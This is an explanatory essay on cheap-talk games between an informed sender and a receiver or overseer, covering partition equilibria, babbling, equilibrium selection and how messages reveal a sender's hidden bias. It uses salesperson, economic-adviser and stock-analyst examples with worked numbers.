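# When varying messages reveal a sender's preferences: cheap talk between a strategic sender and an overseer

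## What it means for a message to be informative

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff, binds nobody and can't be checked by the listener. A stockbroker's tip and a shop assistant's recommendation are both largely cheap talk. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a better-informed sender passes a possibly noisy signal to a receiver, who then takes an action that determines both their payoffs. The receiver in this model knows what the sender wants. In practice receivers often don't, which makes it hard to interpret a change in what the sender says. An adviser who praises a product on Monday and warns against it on Tuesday may be following the facts, pursuing a private interest, choosing words at random or making a mistake.

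### The sender-receiver game

Chung and Harbaugh study advice using the example of a salesperson who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a customer who may also buy nothing. The salesperson benefits only if the customer buys one of them. If the shop pays a higher commission on A, the salesperson has a reason to recommend A even to a customer who would be better off with B.

Wolitzky sets out the order of the game in *Lecture 4* (2024). Chance draws the state θ, which here is the machine that suits the customer. The sender observes θ and chooses a message m. The receiver hears m without seeing θ and takes an action a. Talk is formally "cheap" because each player's payoff depends only on a and θ, not directly on m. Farrell and Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), warn against reading too much into the word, because talk still affects payoffs through the listener's response, and a badly informed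 listener may do something that hurts the speaker too.

Other kinds of communication break one of these assumptions. A worker who signals ability by getting an education spends time and money on the signal. A pianist can prove a minimum level of skill by playing, but not a maximum, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) uses this example for messages that the receiver can verify. A sender who commits to a reporting rule before seeing the state gives up the freedom to choose any message afterward, which is what makes cheap talk suspect.

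Bias, written b, is the gap between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver wants in the same state. In the usual numerical version, the receiver's payoff is −(θ − a)² and the sender's is −(θ + b − a)², so the receiver wants a to equal θ and the sender wants it to equal θ + b. In the shop, the options are washing machines rather than numbers, so b just stands for whether the salesperson earns extra on A. The sender's type is everything the sender knows privately, which is the state and any hidden bias.

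In an equilibrium (in full, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium), no sender could do better by sending a different message, given how the receiver responds. The receiver takes the best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule after every message that some sender sends with positive probability. Bayes' rule doesn't apply after a message that nobody sends, so the definition allows the receiver to hold any belief there.

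### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

Suppose the salesperson picks words without regard to the machines or the commission. The customer learns nothing from them, so she keeps her prior beliefs and does the same thing whatever she hears. No message then serves the salesperson better than any other, so picking words without regard to the facts is a best response. If any unused word would also leave the customer's beliefs unchanged, the salesperson can't gain by switching to one, and neither player has a reason to change strategy. This argument doesn't depend on the salesperson's bias. As Sobel points out, communication can break down completely in this way even between players whose interests are identical.

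Farrell and Rabin give a numerical example of what is lost when messages carry no information. An employer, Rayco, must give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing whether her ability is high or low, and thinks each equally likely. If her ability is high, the demanding job gives her 2 and Rayco 1. If it is low, the undemanding job gives her 1 and Rayco 3. A mismatch gives both nothing. Sally has no reason to lie about her ability, and if Rayco believes her, it gets 2 on average and she gets 1.5. If Rayco ignores her, it always assigns the undemanding job, and its average falls to 1.5 and hers to 0.5. Farrell and Rabin call this babbling equilibrium absurd for two people who share a language, and it is hard to disagree. It still matters to an overseer because it shows that a sender's messages can carry no information even when the sender has no reason to lie.

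### Why messages vary

Messages can vary because the state varies. The salesperson recommends A to one customer and B to the next because their laundry differs. Messages can also vary with the sender's preferences, as when two salespeople with different commissions give the same customer different advice.

Deliberate randomising is a third cause. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that whenever the outcome of a cheap-talk game is random given the state, either the sender randomises over messages in some state or the receiver randomises over actions after some message. Wolitzky gives an example with two equally likely states, where the sender always sends message 2 in state 2 and sends it a third of the time in state 1. On hearing message 2, the receiver puts the probability of state 2 at ½ ÷ (½ + ⅙) = ¾, which is just high enough for it to be willing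 to take the action the sender likes best.

Messages can also contain error, which can enter at two points. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's *Truth and Deception* (2026), the sender sees the state only through a noisy signal, s = θ + ε, and must report it in a language that fits imperfectly, with a discrepancy x. The model penalizes lying, so it isn't cheap talk, but it usefully separates the report into α₀ + α₁s + α₂x. The sender's wish to look better enters through the constant α₀. A receiver who knows the sender's incentives subtracts this constant and isn't deceived by it. A known and steady bias therefore shifts every report by the same amount and adds nothing to the variation among them.

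A sender may also know nothing. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) treats an uninformed sender as a source of noise in some of the messages that informed senders use, but there are other messages that an uninformed sender never sends. "Noise" is a slightly loose word here. Strictly, noise depends on neither the state nor the sender's preferences, but this uninformed sender still prefers higher or lower actions and chooses its messages accordingly.

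### Inferring the state and the bias together

A receiver who is unsure of both the state and the bias has to update on both at once:

P(θ, b | m) ∝ P(m | θ, b) P(θ, b)

The last term is the receiver's belief before hearing anything. The term P(m | θ, b) is the probability that a sender with bias b says m in state θ. Nearly all the difficulty is in this term, because the same words support different conclusions depending on which senders would say them and in which states. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) model a listener who reasons this way about a speaker with a known agenda. They note that a listener unsure of the speaker's bias can put a prior over it and do the same calculation.

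They also ran an experiment in which a contestant with a publicly known goal showed a judge one of five hidden sticks, hoping to persuade the judge that the sticks were long on average (or short, for the rival contestant). The sticks were real evidence rather than cheap talk, but the inference is the same. Among the 485 participants who expected contestants to show their strongest stick, a weakly favourable stick backfired, moving the average judgement to 34.7, away from the contestant's side. Among the 238 who didn't expect this, the average was 50.1, essentially neutral. Both groups saw equally weak evidence but had different beliefs about which stick a contestant would show, P(m | θ, b).

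Back in the shop, suppose that half of all salespeople are neutral and recommend the better machine, while the other half earn more on A and recommend A regardless. Each machine is better half the time, independently of the commission. (These habits are assumptions for the sake of arithmetic; nothing guarantees that they form an equilibrium.)

| Better machine | Salesperson | Prior | Chance of saying "A" | Belief after "A" | Belief after "B" |
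|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | neutral | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A | earns more on A | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | neutral | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | earns more on A | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

When the customer hears "A", her probability that A is better rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does her probability that the salesperson earns more on A. When she hears "B", she becomes certain that B is better and that the salesperson is neutral.

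Adding up the joint formula over states gives the belief about bias alone:

P(b | m) = P(b) P(m | b) / P(m), where P(m | b) = Σ P(m | θ, b) P(θ | b), summed over θ

A message m is informative about the bias b, meaning that it changes the receiver's belief about b, exactly when P(m | b) is not the same for every bias the receiver thinks possible. In the shop, senders with the two biases say "A" with probabilities 1/2 and 1, so the customer learns something about the bias.

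P(m | b) is an average over states, so it can hide differences in what each kind of salesperson says in a given state. Suppose we replace the commission-earner with a salesperson who always recommends the worse machine, perhaps to clear stock. Both kinds now say "A" half the time, so the customer can't tell from the recommendation which kind is speaking until they find out which machine was better. The average also depends on P(θ | b). If shops attach commissions mainly to bad machines, a message that carries information about the machine also carries information about the commission, even if all salespeople would say the same thing in the same state.

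### Different words, same beliefs

Suppose a salesperson calls every poor machine "ordinary" and tosses a coin to decide whether to call each good one "great" or "superb". Customers who hear either "great" or "superb" conclude that the machine is good and buy it. The two words are equivalent messages, so the salesperson reveals nothing by switching between them. This holds even if the salesperson says "superb" nine times in ten, provided that the ratio of "superb" to "great" is the same for every sender type that uses either word. Sobel shows that an unused message in any equilibrium can be brought into use in this way. If the receiver treats it like a message already in use, and the senders of that message split evenly between the two, the outcome does not change.

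Two messages can be equivalent as evidence about the state but not about the sender's bias. Suppose neutral salespeople call a quarter of good machines "superb" and the rest "great", while salespeople on commission call three quarters "superb" and the rest "great". Neither kind uses either word for a poor machine. The customer then learns the same thing about the machine from either word. But if she initially thought the two kinds of salesperson equally likely, she raises her probability of a commission to 3/4 after hearing "superb" and lowers it to 1/4 after hearing "great".

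A message can be informative whatever its words ordinarily mean. In Farrell and Rabin's job example, it is also an equilibrium for Sally to say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as Rayco understands. She can even say "low" when her ability is high and "high" when it is low. A message can therefore be informative without being truthful, because a receiver who knows the code can learn Sally's ability from a statement that is literally false.

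### Measuring information

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the state Θ and the message M it is

I(Θ; M) = Σ P(θ, m) log₂ [ P(θ, m) / (P(θ) P(m)) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of state and message, and with bits as the unit. It equals zero exactly when the messages are independent of the state, as they are under babbling.

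Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the smallest case: two equally likely states, two symbols, and a payoff of 1 to both players if the receiver's action matches the state. Without communication each earns 0.5 on average, and with one symbol per state each earns 1. The message then carries one bit, the most that two equally likely states allow. Now let the sender use the wrong symbol a quarter of the time. The two correct pairings each have probability 3/8 and the two incorrect ones 1/8, against 1/4 for every pairing if state and message were independent, so

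I(Θ; M) = 2 × ⅜ × log₂(1.5) + 2 × ⅛ × log₂(0.5) ≈ 0.439 − 0.25 = 0.189 bits

An error rate of one in four destroys about four fifths of the information, which is more than most people would guess.

Varying the wording does not by itself make a message more informative. If good and poor machines are equally common, the salesperson who flips a fair coin to choose between "great" and "superb" for good machines will use each of those words a quarter of the time and "ordinary" half the time. This is 1.5 bits of variation, of which one bit is information about the machine and half a bit comes from the coin.

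The same formula, with the bias in place of the state, measures how much messages reveal about the sender's preferences. It is zero exactly when the probability of each message is the same for every bias. In the earlier table, the recommendation carries about 0.31 bits of information about the machine and, because the numbers are symmetric, the same amount about the commission. The receiver may or may not use this information, so Garrido-Merchán lists the effect of messages on the receiver's actions as a separate measure.

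### Three comparisons an overseer can make

An overseer who wants to know why a sender's messages vary can compare them across states. For example, the shop's manager can send in some customers who need A and some who need B, and check whether the recommendations match their needs. This test measures how informative the recommendations are about the state, and it requires the manager to know, at least afterwards, what each customer needed. A salesperson who says "A" to everyone may earn a commission on A or may just be babbling. Recommendations that follow the state don't show that the salesperson is neutral either, since a biased sender may still report the state coarsely, for instance by revealing only which of several intervals contains it.

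Repeated messages about one state are a different kind of evidence, because the state and the bias stay fixed. If the manager asks the same salesperson about the same customer ten times, any variation comes from randomising, error, or something the salesperson learned in between. Such contradictions show that some statement was false but not why, and they can count in the sender's favour. Suppose A is the better machine, a neutral salesperson mistakenly says "B" one time in ten, and one on commission always says "A". A single "B" then proves that the salesperson is neutral, while ten straight "A"s raise the probability of a commission from 1/2 to about 0.74, assuming the mistakes are independent. If the salesperson misread the specification sheet, the same mistake will appear in all ten answers, which then provide little more evidence than one.

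The most direct test for bias compares messages about the same state under different incentives, P(m | θ, b) and P(m | θ, b′). The manager equalises the commissions for a week and asks again about the same machines. Where B is better, the commission-earner switches from "A" to "B", while the neutral salesperson says "B" in both weeks. Where A is better, both say "A" in both weeks, so the comparison helps only where B is better. If the sender also randomises or makes mistakes, one changed answer is weak evidence, and the manager has to compare how often each message is sent. The manager also can't change incentives he doesn't know about, so a salesperson whose brother-in-law makes machine A will keep recommending it whatever the commission.

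## How much a sender with a known bias reveals

Suppose everyone in the shop knows about the brother-in-law and exactly how much he matters to the salesperson. The customer then only has to infer the state, but she can't recover it by marking down what the salesperson says about machine A. Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender whose bias is common knowledge still reveals only a range in which the state lies, and that a larger bias generally makes the ranges wider.

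In their model, the state is measured on a scale, so the washing-machine example doesn't fit. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses an economic adviser who knows how large an interest-rate cut the economy needs and always wants a slightly larger one. Let θ be the cut the economy needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The decision maker chooses the cut a. As before, the decision maker loses (θ − a)² and the adviser loses (θ + b − a)², with b > 0. Because losses are squared, the decision maker's best choice is the average of the values of θ it still thinks possible.

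### Why full revelation fails

If the receiver believed every report, an adviser who saw θ would report θ + b and get the cut it wanted (or, near the top of the scale, as close as the scale allows). If the receiver subtracted b from every report, the adviser would add 2b. However much the receiver subtracts, the adviser gains by adding b more than that, so the receiver has no stable rule for recovering the exact state. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the subtraction works because lying carries a penalty for the sender.

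The argument relies on the sender being able to exaggerate slightly, which is always possible on a continuous scale but may not be when there are only a few states. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, the sender's loss is (3/16)² from telling the truth and only (1/16)² from claiming ¼, so the sender lies. If the bias were below 1/8, even the smallest lie would overshoot the sender's preferred action by more than the truth falls short of it, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

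### Why the sender reports intervals

In state θ, the sender's ideal action is θ + b. Between any two actions a < a′ that the receiver chooses in equilibrium, the sender therefore prefers a if θ + b is below their midpoint and a′ if it is above. All the states that lead to a must then lie below all the states that lead to a′, so the states that lead to any one action form an interval. This is called a partition equilibrium, and in it the sender reveals only which interval contains the state.

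The sender's bias b limits the number of intervals. At the state θ* where the sender is indifferent between neighbouring actions a and a′, the sender's preferred action, θ* + b, is midway between them. The receiver chooses a only when the state is at or below θ*, so a can't exceed θ* and is at least b below the midpoint. Since a′ is as far above the midpoint as a is below it, the two actions are at least 2b apart, and only finitely many such actions fit between 0 and 1.

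The same indifference fixes the boundaries. Call three successive boundaries θᵢ₋₁, θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁. The receiver's action in each interval is its midpoint, and a sender exactly at θᵢ must find the two neighbouring actions equally good:

θᵢ + b = ½ [ (θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2 + (θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

This simplifies to

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If two neighboring intervals were equally long, their midpoints would be equally far from the boundary θᵢ, and a sender at θᵢ, who wants θᵢ + b, would choose the higher one. Making the upper interval 4b longer raises its midpoint by 2b, which raises the average of the two actions by b, to θᵢ + b. Both actions are then equally far from what the sender wants, so the sender no longer prefers the higher one.

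If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. L is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1, so the largest possible number of intervals is

N̄ = ⌈ −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two intervals require b < ¼. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, only babbling is left.

### Two worked cases

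With b = 0.1, two intervals are possible but three are not, because 2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The adviser says "low" if the state is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each response, so it is indifferent between the two messages.

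With b = 0.05, three intervals fit, with lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. The boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15, and the actions are 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15.

The receiver's expected loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, because a state falls in an interval of length L with probability L and the variance inside it is L²/12. The table also includes the equilibria with fewer intervals, which exist for the same biases.

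| Bias | Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | 0.016 |

Full revelation would bring the loss to zero. Compared with babbling, the best equilibrium reduces the average loss by 63% when b = 0.1 and by 81% when b = 0.05. With b = 0.1, the receiver's expected loss is 0.0075 after hearing "low" and 0.041 after hearing "high", so the adviser is much more precise when its report goes against its bias.

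Even a tiny bias makes messages about the top of the scale very vague. With b = 0.01 there are seven intervals. The lowest is 0.023 long and the highest is 0.263, so the top message covers more than a quarter of all states, although the two players disagree by only a hundredth of the scale.

This hurts the adviser too. Its expected loss is always the receiver's plus b². With b = 0.1, that is 0.041 in the best equilibrium, compared with 0.01 under full revelation. Before seeing the state, the adviser would therefore choose to commit to telling the truth, but after seeing it, the adviser would want to break that commitment.

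The steady growth of the intervals depends on a uniformly distributed state and a constant bias. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, derives an approximation for small biases that vary by state and for states that aren't equally likely. If higher states are more likely, the receiver already picks an action above the middle of each interval. This offsets the sender's upward bias, so the intervals can stay similar in length. Dilmé also finds that shrinking the bias uniformly across states always improves communication, but shrinking it in only some states can make communication worse. For example, a new central banker who is as hawkish as the old one on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation may communicate less precisely with the private sector, which may leave everyone worse off.

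### What a change of message reveals

Suppose the adviser with b = 0.1 reports a number, and both players take any number below 0.3 to mean "low". If the adviser picks the number at random from the interval that contains the state, 0.05 and 0.22 are equivalent messages, like "great" and "superb" in the shop, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after either. If the number followed the state within the interval, the receiver would cut rates less after hearing 0.05 than after 0.22, so the adviser would stop saying 0.05. When the message moves from 0.22 to 0.41, the receiver learns that the state has gone from below 0.3 to above it.

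In the units of the previous section, the best equilibrium carries about 0.88 bits of information about the state when b = 0.1 and 1.40 bits when b = 0.05.

These figures are slightly too low if the adviser uses one word for states between 0.05 and 0.25 and another for the rest of the low interval. Both groups of states average 0.15, so the receiver acts the same way after either word, although it has learned a little more about the state. The theory determines what the receiver does, but it allows messages to carry extra detail that doesn't affect the decision.

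The receiver learns nothing about the bias from these messages, because the receiver already assigns probability one to the true value of b, and Bayes' rule can't change that. A receiver who knows that b = 0.1 expects the adviser to say "high" in 70% of states, so hearing it that often is not further evidence that the adviser favors rate cuts. The frequency would be evidence only if the bias were hidden. In equilibrium, the adviser could say both "low" and "high" about the same state only if that state were exactly 0.3. If the adviser does so in any other state, the receiver should suspect an error or a mistaken belief about what the adviser wants.

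### Why there are several equilibria, and how to choose among them

An outsider can't work out the bias from the number of distinct messages alone, because the same bias allows several equilibria. With b = 0.05, the sender may distinguish three intervals, two, or none. The argument for babbling also applies to part of the scale. If the receiver treats "middling" and "high" alike, the sender has no reason to distinguish them. Crawford and Sobel proved that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. The theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it.

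The usual choice is the equilibrium with the most intervals. Both players prefer it before the sender sees the state, but some senders prefer a different equilibrium afterwards. With b = 0.1, a sender who sees state 0.4 wants the receiver to choose 0.5, which the receiver does under babbling. In the two-interval equilibrium, the receiver chooses 0.65 instead. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, therefore don't find it convincing to select an equilibrium just because it is better on average.

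The standard ways of ruling out equilibria in signalling games don't help either. They restrict what the receiver may believe after an unused message, but any cheap-talk outcome can arise in an equilibrium that uses every message. Joseph Farrell proposed a stronger test in 1993, which assumes that some messages remain unused and that the receiver understands their ordinary meaning. Suppose b = 0.1, the players are babbling, and the adviser says "the state is below 0.2". If the receiver believed this, it would choose 0.1, which the adviser would prefer to 0.5 exactly when the state is below 0.2. The claim is therefore believable, so babbling fails Farrell's test. The two-interval equilibrium also fails. If the adviser said "the state is above 0.63" and were believed, the receiver would choose about 0.82, which the adviser would prefer to 0.65 exactly when the state is above 0.63. Chen and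 colleagues point out that in the uniform case with squared losses, no equilibrium passes the test when there is more than one.

The "no incentive to separate" condition requires only that a sender in the lowest state do at least as well in equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew its state. With b = 0.1, a sender in state 0 wants the receiver to choose 0.1. If the receiver knew the state, it would choose 0, and the sender would lose 0.01. Under babbling, the receiver chooses 0.5 and the sender loses 0.16, so babbling violates the condition. In the two-interval equilibrium, the receiver chooses 0.15 and the sender loses only 0.0025, so that equilibrium satisfies it.

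In the uniform case, the condition picks out a single equilibrium. The sender in state 0 gets L/2 and wants b, so it is content as long as L is at most 4b. If L is greater than 4b, then 2bN(N + 1) < 1, which is exactly when one more interval fits. An equilibrium therefore passes only when it has the largest possible number of intervals. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium with the maximum number passes, and under a regularity condition all others fail.

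One argument for the condition is that a sender with an upward bias usually wants the receiver to think the state is higher than it is, so it seems odd for the receiver to disbelieve a confession that the state is as low as possible. Chen and colleagues make this argument more precise by letting the sender prove that the state is no higher than it really is. For example, a committee that wants the public to think it deliberated for a long time proves an upper limit on that time when it announces its decision. Allowing this kind of proof creates no new equilibria and eliminates those that fail the condition. If senders could instead prove that the state is no lower than it really is, they would all reveal everything.

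They also add a small chance that the sender is honest and the receiver credulous, or a small cost of lying. As these chances or costs shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain satisfy the condition, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages. With lying costs, the receiver must also respond to higher messages with actions at least as high. Without the restriction on senders, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the original game can remain after honest and credulous players are added. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches a single informative equilibrium by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, and shows that players who keep best-responding to each other converge to it. It also requires monotonic strategies, an assumption that is easier to accept when messages are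 numbers or ordinary words than when they are arbitrary codes. The most informative equilibrium is therefore a sensible benchmark, but experiments are needed to show how people actually play.

### Senders who want the same thing in every state

The economic adviser wants a larger cut when the economy needs a larger one, and this common interest makes partial communication possible. Many senders have no such interest in common with the receiver. A salesperson paid per sale wants the sale whether the machine is good or bad, and a job applicant wants the employer to think highly of her whatever her ability. If one message gave such a sender a higher payoff than another, the sender would never send the worse one, whatever the state, so all the messages it uses must give it the same payoff.

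With a single issue and a receiver who acts on the expected state, a sender who always prefers a higher estimate can't communicate anything useful, because every message must produce the same estimate. Useful communication can be possible when the receiver randomises. In Wolitzky's two-state example from the previous section, the sender likes action 2 best, and message 2 makes the receiver just willing to take it. If the receiver always did so, the sender would never send message 1. Instead, the receiver takes action 2 half the time and action 0 otherwise, which gives the sender an average payoff of 1, the same as from message 1.

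With several issues, the sender can inform the receiver by comparing them. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and the value of each to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer can purchase at most one and has an outside option, known only to the buyer, whose value is drawn from the same range. The seller only wants to make a sale. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 without advice. The buyer's expected payoff also rises, from 0.625 to about 0.72. The seller has no reason to lie because a sale is equally likely whichever good the seller names.

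The example is symmetric, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that a credible comparison also exists when the sender cares more about one issue. They consider a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are and wants its audience to think both are serious, but cares four times as much about the first. If the audience took the network's word for which scandal is more serious, the network would always name the first. The audience can allow for this by interpreting the messages differently.

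Suppose the two scandals' seriousness levels, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The network plays up the second scandal when θ₂ − ½ is greater than about 0.36 × (θ₁ − ½), and otherwise plays up the first. Playing up the first raises the audience's estimate of θ₁ from 0.5 to only 0.56 and lowers its estimate of θ₂ to 0.26. Playing up the second raises the estimate of θ₂ to 0.74 and lowers the estimate of θ₁ to only 0.44. With weights of 4 and 1 on the estimates of θ₁ and θ₂, both messages are worth 2.5 to the network, so it has no reason to misreport.

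The proof rotates a line through a point inside the square of possible states, with the sender reporting which side of the line the state is on. After half a turn the two sides have swapped places, so any advantage of one message over the other has changed sign and must have been zero at some angle in between. Chakraborty and Harbaugh extend this to two or more issues and to any continuous sender preferences that the receiver knows and that don't depend on the state. If the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the receiver's estimates, the sender can reveal almost everything on all but one dimension.

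The sender gains by communicating if it prefers a high estimate on one issue to middling estimates on all of them, like the seller, who needs only one attractive product. A sender with the opposite preference would do better to stay silent, and Wolitzky doubts whether an informative equilibrium is reasonable in that case.

Wolitzky also raises a more basic objection, that a sender who is indifferent among its messages has no positive reason to let the state decide which one it sends. Suppose the seller of two goods has a slight private reason to favour one of them, unrelated to quality. This reason would then seem to determine the recommendation, and the buyer would learn about the seller's tastes instead of the goods. Chakraborty and Harbaugh answer part of this objection. They show that communication survives if the sender is unlikely enough to have different preferences from those the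 receiver expects, or if there are finitely many kinds of preference and more issues than kinds. They also show that a sender whose preferences depend only slightly on the state gains only slightly by deviating. But Wolitzky's objection concerns small private preferences of any kind, which an exactly indifferent sender would follow however weak they were, and he regards the matter as unsettled.

### When the sender's ranking is the reverse of the receiver's

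The remaining case is a sender who disagrees with the receiver about everything. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver can't benefit from anything the sender says. But two players can rank the actions in opposite orders without their payoffs being exact opposites. In the working draft *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) examine this case.

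With only two actions, such as buying and not buying, opposite rankings rule out informative communication. Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that an informative equilibrium requires at least one state in which both players want a purchase and another in which neither does. If there were no state in which both wanted a purchase, the sender would send the message most likely to produce a purchase only when the sender alone wanted one. The receiver would therefore know not to buy on hearing it, and the message would have no effect. One state of each kind isn't always enough, because the receiver may have too much at stake in the states where the two disagree. Agreement in every state guarantees an informative equilibrium.

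The result does not hold with three actions. Each cell in the following game gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's. In every state, the two players rank left, centre and right in opposite orders.

| State | Prior | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |

The sender sends m₁ in state 1 and m₂ in state 3, and tosses a coin between them in state 2. After m₁, the receiver thinks states 1 and 2 are equally likely. Left and right are then each worth 2 to it and centre is worth 1.5, so it tosses a coin between left and right. After m₂, it thinks states 2 and 3 are equally likely and chooses centre, which is worth 2.5 to it, while left and right are each worth 2.

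The sender has no reason to deviate. Sending m₁ gives it an average of 2 in any state, while m₂ gives it 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state. It therefore prefers m₁ in state 1 and m₂ in state 3, and is indifferent in state 2. Both players average 2.25, compared with 2 under babbling. (Kamada and Siththaranjan's draft gives 11/4, but the payoffs in its own table add up to 9/4. The informative equilibrium is better for both players either way.)

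Both players gain because centre is a poor compromise in state 1 and a good one in state 3, and the messages lead the receiver to choose it more often when it is good. This mutual gain requires at least three states. Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that with two states and opposite rankings, the receiver does equally well in every equilibrium, so it never benefits from the sender's messages.

They also prove that whenever the rankings are opposite and the equilibrium is informative, the receiver sometimes randomises and the sender uses every message in more than one state, so no single message reveals the state. The sender's coin toss in state 2 differs from the economic adviser's random choice of numbers within an interval, because the adviser's numbers all lead to the same action. Here, a sender in state 2 can send either message, but the receiver responds differently to each because m₁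 rules out state 3 and m₂ rules out state 1.

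## When messages reveal a hidden bias

A customer who knows nothing about the brother-in-law could ask the salesperson whether he has a reason to favour machine A. He would say no, and so would a salesperson who had no such reason. Direct claims about bias are therefore usually uninformative in equilibrium. When the bias is private, the receiver has to infer both the bias and the state from what the sender says, and advice about the state can reveal a lot about the sender.

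### Why a claim to be unbiased is worthless

Suppose all sender types rank the receiver's responses in the same order. For example, every salesperson would rather be trusted than suspected. Then, as with the salesperson paid per sale, nobody sends a message that gets a worse response than another message would. Every message in use therefore gets the same response, unless a sender likes two responses equally. Saying "I get nothing extra on either machine" then has no more effect on the customer than anything else a salesperson says.

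In Wolitzky's formal version for two actions, every equilibrium is uninformative if the sender always wants the receiver to take action 1 rather than action 0. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, find the same problem in a model of two groups, either of which may be bent on conflict. In their basic model, promising peace has no direct effect on a group's payoff, and the promise carries no information. It can carry some information if making it lowers the payoffs of the two types of group by different amounts, even if the reductions are tiny.

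Strictly, the argument is about the receiver's response, not its beliefs. If the customer will buy machine A whatever she learns about the commission, a biased salesperson loses nothing by confessing his bias, and his confession could be informative. But he won't confess if the information would change what she does.

### What advice about the state reveals about bias

The argument fails if some senders want a different response from others. Aligned senders, whose bias is zero, want a low action when the state is low, and this is enough to make communication possible.

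Suppose the state is either low (0) or high (1), with equal probability, and the receiver loses (θ − a)² as before. Eighty percent of senders are aligned and report the state truthfully. The other 20% want the highest action they can get in either state, so they always say "high". Out of 100 senders, 40 are aligned and see a high state, 40 are aligned and see a low state, 10 are biased and see a high state, and 10 are biased and see a low state. The 40 aligned senders who see a high state and all 20 biased senders say "high". Fifty of these 60 senders have seen a high state.

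| Message | Share of senders | Chance that the state is high | Chance that the sender is biased | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "high" | 60% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| "low" | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first section only assumed that the salespeople had similar habits. Here the habits form an equilibrium. The receiver responds to each message with the average state given that message, which is its best choice. An aligned sender wants 1 in the high state, and 0.83 is closer to 1 than 0 is. In the low state it wants 0 and gets it by saying "low". A biased sender prefers 0.83 to 0 in both states. If other messages are available, the receiver can treat them all like "low", so nobody gains by using them.

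The receiver learns about the sender's preferences even though the sender never states them. A sender that says "low" must be aligned, because a biased sender that said "low" would not get the action it wants. The message carries 0.61 bits of information about the state and 0.17 bits about the bias.

"High" is much weaker evidence, since two thirds of the senders who say it are aligned. If the receiver finds out that the state was high, the chance of bias falls back to 0.20, because both kinds of sender say "high" in that state. If the state was low, the sender is certainly biased. A receiver who hears from the same sender again can use what it has learned, which changes how senders behave from the start.

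A sender who says "high" can't get a higher action by adding "and I'm unbiased". Everyone who says "high", including the aligned senders, wants the highest action available, so they would all add the claim if it raised the action.

The bias also has to be large enough to affect what the sender says. If the biased senders wanted an action only 0.3 above the state, lying in the low state would put the action further above their preferred one than the truth would leave it below, as in the earlier example with four states. Both kinds of sender would then report truthfully, and the overseer would learn nothing about bias from their messages.

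### Why good news is harder to believe

Stock analysts often have more than two things to report. Morgan and Stocken's *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (2003) studies an investor who doesn't know whether an analyst's incentives match her own. The analyst knows the variable that matters to the investor and his own bias, which is zero with some probability and nonzero otherwise.

They find that any doubt about incentives makes full revelation impossible. If the investor believed every report, a biased analyst would exaggerate, just as the economic adviser would. This holds however rare biased analysts are, because in equilibrium every possible type, even an unlikely one, must have a reason to stick to its strategy.

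Morgan and Stocken also find that aligned analysts can credibly convey unfavourable information under certain conditions, but never favourable information. For example, suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and a fifth of analysts have an upward bias of at least 0.7. In one equilibrium, aligned analysts report any state below 0.69 exactly and say "buy" for any higher state, while biased analysts always say "buy". The investor believes exact reports and chooses 0.69 after "buy".

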